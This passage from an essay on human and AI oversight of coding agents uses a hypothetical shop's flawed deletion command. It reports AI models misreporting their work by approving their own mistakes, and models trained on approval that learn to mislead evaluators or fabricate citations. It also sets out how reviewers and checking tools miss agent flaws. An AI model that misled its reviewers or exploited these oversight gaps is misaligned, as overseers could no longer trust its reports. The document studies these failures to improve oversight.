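Suppose the engineer handles sixty requests a day. If one in fifty is flawed, she can expect a flaw about once a day. If the agent improves until only one in 5,000 is flawed, she can expect one about every four months. She gets less practice at recognising flaws and has less reason to expect one, but each check takes as long as before. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* presents research by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate human overseers as AI becomes more reliable.

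A good record is evidence of reliability, but it mostly reflects ordinary cases. In the earlier example, 95% of the agent's 1,000 proposals were sound, but only 70% were sound in hard cases. If the engineer relies on the overall record when she reviews a hard case, she will check it too lightly. She probably also remembers the record as better than it is, because when she misses a flaw, she believes the proposal was sound until a customer complains.

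Once a reviewer approves commands out of habit, her answer depends on the agent's past performance and adds almost nothing to what the agent has already said about the current command. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Reviewers also develop shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight. One shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. That would have missed the flawed command at the shop, which passed every test. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the interviews cannot show how common such shortcuts are.

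### Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated reviewer would take over most of these decisions for many customers. To support the change, it published an experiment on how well people had been making these decisions.

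Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew the work as a coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

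Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught 6 of the 116 commands it let through, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so in this experiment they helped least where the automated reviewer failed.

Testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habit or fatigue could explain this drop, but not why about five in six testers approved the command even near the start. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the beginning.

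Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was asking customers to accept fewer approval prompts and poor human performance supported that change. It published the figures in a product announcement. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which offers some protection against bias, but independent researchers would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on the exact percentages.

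The artificial setting could have made people look like worse reviewers than they are. The testers had nothing at stake, and some may have assumed that nobody would let them do real damage in a test. An engineer responsible for her company's customer records has more reason to read carefully. But people often try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while the shop's deletion command looks routine, so reviewers might miss it even more often.

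Because the experiment used one command per person, it cannot show whether every tester had roughly a one-in-seven chance of noticing the danger or whether one tester in seven read every prompt and the others read none. In the first case an employer might reduce the number of prompts, and in the second it would do better to choose different reviewers. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers rejected, so the experiment cannot distinguish people who recognised the danger from people who rejected prompts freely.

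### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in everyday use, up from the 93% in its earlier article. It says most prompts are probably for safe commands, but that the rate is high enough to suggest many users click without reading.

An approval rate alone does not show how well a reviewer detects flawed proposals. Suppose 30 of the agent's 1,000 proposals are flawed. An engineer who rejects exactly those 30 and one who rejects 30 at random both approve 97%, but the second lets about 29 of the flawed proposals through. If only one proposal in 1,000 were flawed, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The Durham police officers' frequent agreement with the HART algorithm is hard to interpret for the same reason. To interpret such a rate, an organisation needs to know how many of the proposals deserved rejection, which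 is why Anthropic's planted commands are more informative than its usage figures.

For comparison, the company also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code sometimes presents before starting a larger piece of work, so they are clearly willing to refuse the agent in some situations. But users may reject a plan that contains no mistake because they prefer a different approach, and changing course is easy before the work has begun. The gap between 39% and the 3% for permission prompts therefore doesn't measure how much less carefully people read the prompts, though it is consistent with people thinking harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones.

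The 97% figure covers only the permission prompts that users still received. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The shop's deletion command would fall into that category.

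### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject sound proposals. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the AI was right on 68.9% of the full test set of 952 questions, while the majority answer of people working without it was right on 49.9%. Only the AI was right on 266 questions, and only the people were right on 85. If a reviewer with the same strengths as these people had overridden the AI at every disagreement, accuracy would have fallen by 19 percentage points.

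People sometimes reject correct advice. Among the 191 questions on which the AI was least confident, Xu and colleagues found 20 on which one of its two suggestions was correct but the majority chose another answer. On 15 questions, two wrong suggestions led the majority away from a correct answer that people without AI had found. When people ignored good suggestions in reading tasks, they seemed to have formed a firm opinion on their first reading. People can evidently anchor on their own first answers too, and judge-first procedures have to allow for this.

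Lane and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that specialists may dismiss AI recommendations because they trust their own judgement more. But in their own experiment, experts did not respond differently from the other evaluators. GPT-4's bare recommendations improved decisions there, so evaluators who ignored them would on average have chosen worse.

If the engineer at the shop rejects a sound command, she delays the project, and the developer who asked for the command will complain that afternoon. If she wrongly approves a deletion, weeks may pass before a family notices that its orders have vanished. The complaints she hears will therefore push her towards approval, even if her employer sets no quota or deadline.

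Simply telling reviewers to distrust the AI would make them less likely to accept its mistakes but more likely to reject its correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people sought and followed AI advice less when the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones. They also became more accurate and more willing to say "I don't know", though still far less willing than people without AI. But the advice was always wrong, so ignoring all of it would have helped participants as much as learning to recognise bad advice.

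A useful reviewer accepts good proposals much more often than bad ones. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, people adopted the AI's suggestions only 16 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. A general warning would probably lower the adoption of both right and wrong suggestions. To widen the gap, the engineer needs information that helps her tell good proposals from bad ones, such as a list of accounts that share an email address but have different first names.

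## Using AI tools to check AI proposals

Compiling such a list by hand would take the engineer more than eleven hours, at ten seconds to compare each of the 4,112 pairs of customer records, and she has to answer the agent's request within minutes. A checking tool, a second AI system that helps the reviewer assess the overseen system's proposals, could compile the list almost at once. But the tool may have the same faults as the agent, and the engineer may check less carefully because she has it.

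People often need AI help with review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns rulings that courts can make when one side fails to respond. People who checked the requirements for such a ruling alone did worse than an AI assistant on every requirement, and people who worked with the assistant generally did better than either people or the assistant alone. In software, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises work by McAleese and colleagues (2024), whose critic models found more bugs than unaided people did. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, although a person and a critic together did so less often than the critic alone.

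### What a tool gives the reviewer

A checking tool can return several kinds of output, and many tools return more than one:

- Evidence is material that the reviewer judges for herself, such as a list of matching accounts with different first names.
- A critique names a possible flaw, for example that the command would delete people who share a family address.
- A verdict says whether the proposal is safe.
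- A confidence score says how likely the tool considers its verdict to be right.

A human reviewer who sees only an AI tool's verdict can miss concerns that the tool described. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude 5.5 models reviewed software patches that looked plausible but were wrong. In 163 reviews, the model described a specific concern about how the patch worked but passed the patch anyway, perhaps because it judged that the task did not require the behaviour in question. When the models rejected a patch, they usually gave evidence that a person could check. Of 232 rejections, 216 included a concrete input and its output, or a command that the model had run and its result.

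### What tools and overseen systems share

Ghanem breaks down what two AI systems can have in common. The table applies most of his categories to the shop.

| What the tool and the agent share | How the tool could repeat the agent's mistake | How the shop could look for the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learnt from public code that uses an email address to identify a customer | Ask the vendors how far their data overlap |
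| Base model | Both descend from one model and have nearly the same weaknesses | Compare the tool's misses on the agent's flaws with its misses on seeded faults |
| Vendor and training procedure | The tool favours work that resembles its own | Hide which model wrote each proposal |
| Prompts and retrieval sources | Both read the shop's documentation, which treats one address as one customer | Compare the two systems' settings and sources |
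| Standard of correctness | Both apply the shop's written rule, and the rule is wrong | Ask the person responsible for the rule |

Buying the tool from another vendor changes only some of these rows. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine language models. At least 62% of the programs had security vulnerabilities, and the models made broadly the same coding errors. The shop could change the retrieval sources more easily, by withholding its documentation from the tool, but the tool would then have less information about what the shop wants.

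An AI tool can be useful for checking a proposal even when it is the same model that wrote it. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 of their own programs that a mathematical proof had shown to be vulnerable, and the models recognised the problem in 70 of them. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models that had updated old programs caught about 68% of the cases in which they had accidentally changed what a program did. However, one model approved all of its own mistakes. Several models correctly explained how the old and new versions of the programming language differed, but then said that the program's behaviour had not changed.

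Reviewing a draft helps only if it covers something the writer has not already checked. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that self-review helped OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 but did not help Claude Opus 4.7. The most plausible explanation in the paper is that Claude had already caught, while writing, most of the errors it could find.

A different model may catch more errors because it notices different ones or because it is a better reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not catch significantly fewer than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining models. Song also could not verify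 all the same-model records. Because the errors were planted, the experiment shows how much two reviewers' findings overlap, but not whether a model is especially likely to miss its own mistakes.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. A measure of shared mistakes has to remove this chance agreement:

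similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models' results actually matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 divided by 0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this formula in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability that each model assigns to each answer.

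Goel and colleagues measured how similar the mistakes of 130 models were, comparing each model with others of similar ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The researchers also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten percentage points higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

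In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if models chose wrong answers at random. Models from the same company overlapped more, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

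Because of this overlap, a tool can make the system it checks look better than it is. If both choose the same wrong answer, the tool marks it as correct.

More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. To show how much information this leaves, the researchers used a standard formula for the effective number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and ρ their average error correlation:

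effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 would provide about as much information as 1.4 independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) similarly found that nine leading models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a smaller, openly available one was only 0.07, but the smaller models were much less accurate, and adding them did not always help. On the same 400 pairs, the majority vote of GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven models.

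These tests may overstate the problem. A multiple-choice question often has one especially tempting wrong option, so two models could both choose it without having much else in common. Mistakes in the answer key also make accurate models appear to err together, which matters most when the models make few real errors. None of the tests involved approving an agent's actions. Still, models' errors overlapped in several kinds of task, so an organisation has no good reason to assume that its tool and its agent err independently.

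### The same geometrical mistake in many programs

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents and identifies some of the mistakes the programs shared. The researchers used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts at the anti-missile program. Forty-eight passed the entry tests, and 27 of those never failed in the million tests that followed.

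Most of the faulty programs got the same two conditions wrong. Both conditions tested whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, so the program had to find the smallest circle containing all three. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a triangle with roughly equal sides, the two circles are the same, but for a long, flat triangle, the circle through the points can be far larger than necessary. Different agents made this mistake in all three languages. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed exactly the same tests.

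Combining programs still helped. The average program failed 387 tests, while the average group of three, taking the majority answer, failed 131. But a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the first average, and two better programs could easily outvote it. Voting mostly removed mistakes that only one program made, and the shared mistake was harder to remove. About 68% of the groups never failed, but the rest failed 416 tests on average, close to the 429 on which at least two programs had failed together.

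*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Taking the majority answer of five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

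### What a clean report does to the reviewer

A tool's effect also depends on what the reviewer does after reading its report. As an invented example, suppose the engineer working alone catches 60% of flaws, whether the agent made them or outsiders planted them. Her checking tool catches 80% of the flaws that outsiders planted but only 50% of those the agent made, because it shares some of the agent's assumptions. In the table, she accepts every correct warning from the tool.

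| Who checks | Outsiders' flaws caught | The agent's flaws caught |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer alone | 60 | 60 |
| The tool alone | 80 | 50 |
| Both, and she still catches 60% of what the tool misses | 92 | 80 |
| Both, but after a clean report she catches only 20% of what the tool misses | 84 | 60 |

The tool finds 50 of the agent's 100 flaws. If she checks as carefully as before, she finds 30 of the other 50, and together they catch 80. If a clean report reassures her so much that she finds only 10 of the other 50, they catch 60, as many as she caught without the tool. If she stopped checking altogether, they would catch only 50, and the shop would be worse off than without the tool.

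A trial using flaws from outsiders would not reveal this. The number caught would rise from 60 to 84 even though the engineer was less careful, and the shop would conclude that the tool worked well. The tool's coincident-failure ratio with the agent, 2.5 in this example, would show the shared faults but not the change in the engineer's behaviour. The shop could detect that change only by comparing her work with and without the tool on flaws like the agent's.

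The table is also optimistic, because the flaws that the tool misses may be harder for the engineer to catch too. If she caught only 40% of them even at her most careful, she and the tool together would catch 70 of the agent's flaws instead of 80.

Research on automation bias distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). The radiology readers who overlooked cancers that the computer had left unmarked made errors of omission. The effect of a tool on people's own checking varies widely. In the court-ruling experiment, there were only a few cases per requirement in which people followed the assistant's advice and made a mistake that unaided people avoided.

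### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested which parts of a tool's output help people and which mislead them. They collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers used these labels as the answer key.

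The checking tool was also a Gemini model, with extra training in fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It came from the same vendor as the system it checked, but its quotations came word for word from websites. Its verdicts were right on 87.7% of the sentences, while online workers without help were right 75.1% of the time individually, and 80.6% when the researchers took the majority answer for each sentence.

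The researchers calculated the tool's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and measuring how often the usable runs gave the same verdict. On 280 sentences, no more than 62% of the runs agreed. The tool was right on 60.5% of these, while the unaided workers' majority verdict was right on 71.3%. Leaving these sentences to people and the others to the tool brought overall accuracy to 89.3%.

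Ten new groups, averaging 72 workers each, then checked the difficult sentences. One group worked without help. The other nine each saw a different selection from the tool's output, such as search results alone, a verdict alone, or everything including the confidence score. One of the nine saw two sets of arguments for opposite verdicts. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for the most informative comparison.

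| What the workers saw | Tool's verdict right | Tool's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the tool | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the tool's accuracy of 60.5%.)

Showing workers only the evidence helped them when the tool's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the tool's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the verdict was right but did serious harm when it was wrong. Workers relied on wrong verdicts despite several on-screen warnings that the tool could mislead them and a bonus worth an hour's pay for accurate answers.

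Of these findings, the harm from wrong verdicts is the best supported. Evidence alone was the only one of nine kinds of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, but with that many comparisons, one moderately significant result could be partly luck. Its lead over the version with reasoning and verdicts, 73.3% against 69.8%, could also be due to chance. The two opposing sets of arguments neither misled workers nor helped them. That group had more than twice as much text to read as most other groups, and some workers may have ignored it.

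For the combined method, Jain and colleagues had 264 workers check the difficult sentences with evidence alone, took the majority answer, and used the tool's verdict on the rest. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the tool alone.

With this method, reviewers don't see the mistakes the tool makes with high confidence. The tool made about 236 mistakes, and no person checked roughly 125 of them because its confidence was above the threshold. Even if people had been right about every sentence they checked, overall accuracy could not have exceeded about 93.5%. The confidence score measured how often one model gave the same verdict. If the shop's tool had learnt that one address means one customer, it might apply that rule in all 50 runs, and the engineer would never see the request.

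Sending only uncertain cases to a person also differs from having a person approve each action. People who checked all the sentences with the tool's help did better than people without it, but no better than the tool alone.

### After the workers had practised

The researchers later tested workers from the same pool again, after many had gained experience. Individual workers without help were right on 74.1% of the difficult sentences, up from 67.3%. This was slightly better than less experienced workers had done with the quoted evidence.

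The evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, now lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. In the combined method, practised workers were 90.3% accurate without help and 90.5% accurate with evidence.

Practice may also explain part of the earlier 91.3%, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. Workers who had taken part before could join that round, and the researchers compared its results with those of people newer to the task. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to report the results, which tends to overstate how well a method will work on new material.

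Because of the reversal, an employer can learn little about experienced reviewers from a trial with new ones. It might buy a tool because it helped people in their first week, then keep it after it had begun to mislead them. The employer would also need to consider training as an alternative, since practice raised accuracy about as much as the evidence had.

### Source text, selected passages or an explanation

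Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national research agency CSIRO, compared three ways of helping people verify an AI's answers. Their 162 participants judged answers that a language model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as a study's location or main finding. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong on purpose. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw an AI's explanation.

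| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers that people accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers that people rejected | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |

(The last row follows from the two above it, given that 30% of the answers were wrong.)

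People who read the explanations missed more than half of the wrong answers. They still did well overall because most answers were right and they accepted nearly all of those. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, so a manager who looked only at the first two rows would probably choose the explanations. With an agent that is right even more often, the problem would be even harder to see from overall accuracy.

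The experiment tested explanations under unfavourable conditions. The same model wrote the answers and the explanations, although participants read that a different AI had checked the answers. The researchers had also told the model to justify each answer, and it objected to only some of the wrong ones. A tool told to look for faults might mislead people less. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and professionals might read more critically.

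Selected passages have drawbacks too. People who saw them rejected about 16% of the correct answers, compared with about 9% for people who had the whole article. When an answer combined information from several parts of an article, people with the whole article were the most accurate, though the difference between them and people who saw passages could be due to chance.

The passages also came from a search for text resembling the AI's answer. A similar search at the shop would find accounts with the same email address, surname and street, which is what the engineer saw when she opened five pairs herself. To show that some accounts belong to different members of a family, the tool would have to look for differences, such as first names or dates of birth. Leaving out the verdict does not help if the tool selects evidence based on the agent's assumption.

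### When the reviewer cannot use the evidence

Evidence is useful only to someone who can interpret it. The customer-service manager who cannot read database commands would learn nothing from the command's technical output, so he needs the tool to tell him in plain words that the command would delete the record of Mrs Patel's son. Experts will increasingly face the same difficulty as AI systems propose work that takes days to check. The strongest argument for critiques and verdicts is that such reviewers would otherwise have to guess.

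A reviewer who cannot assess the evidence for an AI tool's verdict adds little by agreeing with it. The tool is then the real check, and the organisation should judge it by how many of the overseen system's own flaws it catches. A critique is more useful if it includes a reproducible failure, because reviewers can then often confirm a flaw they could not have found themselves. This does not help them with flaws the tool misses.

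AI tools also have particular trouble with questions about purpose. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares AI reviews with 1,912 concerns that people had raised about instruction files for coding agents. The AI reviewers found 5% to 7% of the concerns that they could check against facts, and at most 2.2% of those about whether an instruction should exist at all. These figures leave out valid concerns that only the AI raised, so its reviews may still have been useful. But they suggest that a clean report is weak evidence that the shop should be deleting these customers at all.

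For factual checks, an ordinary program may be safer than a language model. Ghanem prefers such deterministic checks, which follow fixed rules, wherever they exist. However, these checks have limited coverage. For example, a program that feeds software random inputs can find crashes but will not detect that the software quietly leaks data.

At the shop, a short database query could list every pair of accounts that the command would treat as duplicates even though their first names differ. The list would contain no verdict or persuasive prose, and the engineer could spot the families in it within seconds. She would still have to decide whether Liz and Elizabeth are the same customer.

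Somebody has to think of that query, though. If an AI tool writes it after reading the command and the shop's documentation, the query may only confirm that every deleted account shares an email address with an older one. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* similarly notes that AI-written software tests often capture what a program does instead of what its makers intended. A former support worker would probably ask about first names straight away, which the engineer who wrote the documentation might not think to do.

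## Blind spots that people and AI systems share

Suppose the shop hides the agent's explanation from the engineer and gives her no checking tool. Before she sees any command, she writes down how she would recognise a duplicate customer. If she writes "same email address", she has made the agent's mistake without any influence from the agent. When she then finds the same rule in the agent's command, the match will look like confirmation.

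An agent may make the same mistakes as its reviewer because it learnt from text that contains people's misconceptions, or because its developers trained it on human approval, which cannot penalise errors that people overlook. AI systems can also shape a reviewer's blind spots. The engineer may have learnt the email rule from an AI system, or she may have let AI do this kind of work for so long that she can no longer do it well herself.

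### Misconceptions in the training text

If models pick up human misconceptions, their wrong answers should resemble people's wrong answers. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) tested this with 3,202 multiple-choice questions from educational tests. Each question had one right and three wrong options and had been answered by at least 50 students. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time, depending on the model. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. The largest Qwen model made far fewer mistakes than the smallest (435 against 1,781), but its mistakes matched the students' most common one slightly more often.

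The overlap depended on the format. When the models rated the text of each option separately instead of choosing a letter, the match fell to between 39% and 44%. The probabilities that models gave to the wrong options also followed the students' choices only loosely, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.37 in the format that showed the stronger link. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.)

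Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios and asked them to choose which of two endings was more likely. In one, a pot of soup is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The soup is not on the stove, so it gets colder, but people and models often answered "warmer".

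People were right 71% of the time. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, their accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the answers of Gemma-4-12b, a small Google model. That figure is the high end because, of the 46 models, this one fitted people best. On a further set of scenarios that differed only in irrelevant details, such as which food was on the table, the correlation was 0.40.

Later in the session, a second group retried the questions they had got wrong. They tended to repeat their mistakes, and some defended them, so carelessness does not explain the human errors. The stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 (right 90% of the time) and GPT-5.2 (87%), matched the human pattern less closely because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

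*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines the mistakes that people and AI models make on puzzles from the ARC collection. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, the researchers searched for a short program that would produce exactly that answer. They found one for about half of the mistakes made by people and for a slightly larger share of those made by two AI models, one of which they ran at three levels of reasoning effort.

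People and models tended to settle on rules that were too simple. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to colour the least common shape red. Many people coloured the rightmost shape instead, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. The shop's agent made a similar mistake when it matched customers by email address, which worked on every record in the test copy but failed on the live database.

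LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human mistakes from machine mistakes on the same puzzles. They measured success by AUC, which here is the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen machine mistake as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guesswork. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69. Models were more likely to add unnecessary arithmetic, for example, while people more often left out a single drawing or colouring step. For the two model settings that were more accurate than people, the scores were only 0.57 to 0.63, which could be due to chance.

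A reviewer who goes wrong on the same cases as the system is useless as a check on it, even if she makes a different kind of mistake. Here the overlap was modest. Across 400 puzzles, the correlation between people's and models' success rates was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the model settings. Three of the four settings used the same model, so some of the closer agreement among them is to be expected.

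Together, the studies suggest that people and models share some errors, but far from all of them. The cause is less clear. Two solvers can choose the same wrong answer because one learnt it from the other, or because it is nearly right and anyone in a hurry would choose it. All the participants were also solving problems rather than reviewing solutions, and a person who would get a problem wrong might still see the mistake in someone else's answer. The results therefore apply most directly to reviewers who work out their own answer before comparing it with the system's.

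### What training on approval rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models after their initial training on text. People rate a model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict those ratings. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores higher. This process can reward a wrong answer as much as a right one if the raters like both equally.

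Training an AI system on human judgements can lower the share of its flaws that human reviewers catch, because the training mostly removes flaws that people notice. Suppose an AI agent makes 50 obvious flaws, of which an engineer catches 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which she catches 20%. She catches 55 of the 100, and 45 escape. Its developers then train the agent on the judgements of people like her, and it stops making 40 of the obvious flaws. She catches 19 of the remaining 60. Her catch rate has fallen from 55% to 32%, although she is as careful as before and slightly fewer flaws escape (41 instead of 45).

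The second way is worse. If training also teaches the agent to produce new flaws that look fine, raising the number of subtle ones from 50 to 70, then 57 flaws escape. A falling catch rate alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the second effect. One of their models answered questions about long stories, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one built for this task and one built from general ratings of chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this substitute because their evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own.

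Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task | Judgements that were wrong, before → after training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
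| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved their work more often. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot come from the model correcting its easier-to-spot mistakes.

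On the programming task, the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's output than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed all of the evaluator's tests, whereas the untrained model's faulty programs typically failed the first one. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

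### The dispute about Wen's experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the training code and concluded that much of the effect may come from an unrealistic set-up. The software had cut the stories so short that in roughly 86% to 88% of cases the model being trained could not have worked out the right answer. The reward model never saw the story at all, so it could not tell whether an answer was correct. This left the model being trained with little to learn except how to make its answers sound right.

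Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. With the newer model but the original shortened stories and uninformed grader, accuracy hardly improved, but it also did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems fragile. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although there, too, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

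Wen's team defended the design in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argued that a reward model without access to the article realistically imitates people with limited time, who cannot check a long article either. They also said that many companies cannot afford to train models on long texts.

Nobody disputes that the evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but critics question whether ordinary training would produce such models. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems optimised for users' reactions. The repeat suggests that the danger depends on what the raters can see. Raters reward correct answers when they have the evidence, but persuasive ones when they have only the argument.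 An agent trained on approvals from engineers who saw only its summaries would therefore be rewarded for being persuasive.

Even raters who can see everything may give unreliable feedback. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and participants missed 91% of the swaps. Such ratings partly reflect how the question is asked. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), fluent wording and citations can also hide factual errors from human evaluators.

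Citations are a good test case because an invented reference looks as sound as a real one to anyone who does not look it up. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to models from different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in models that had only learnt from text to 56.7% in models with later training. Asking for sources made fabrication much more common in the later models but not, overall, in the original early ones. Naboulsi also built a simple grader that scored only surface features of the citations, without checking whether the citations existed. It scored the later models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

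This is what we would expect if approval had rewarded fabrication, but a model that had only learnt to follow instructions would also supply references when asked. Naboulsi predicted that the increase would be largest where the temptation to fabricate was greatest, but it was not. The paper's conclusion is "possibly, but not proven". To settle the question, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether the fabrications change too.

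### When people learn from AI

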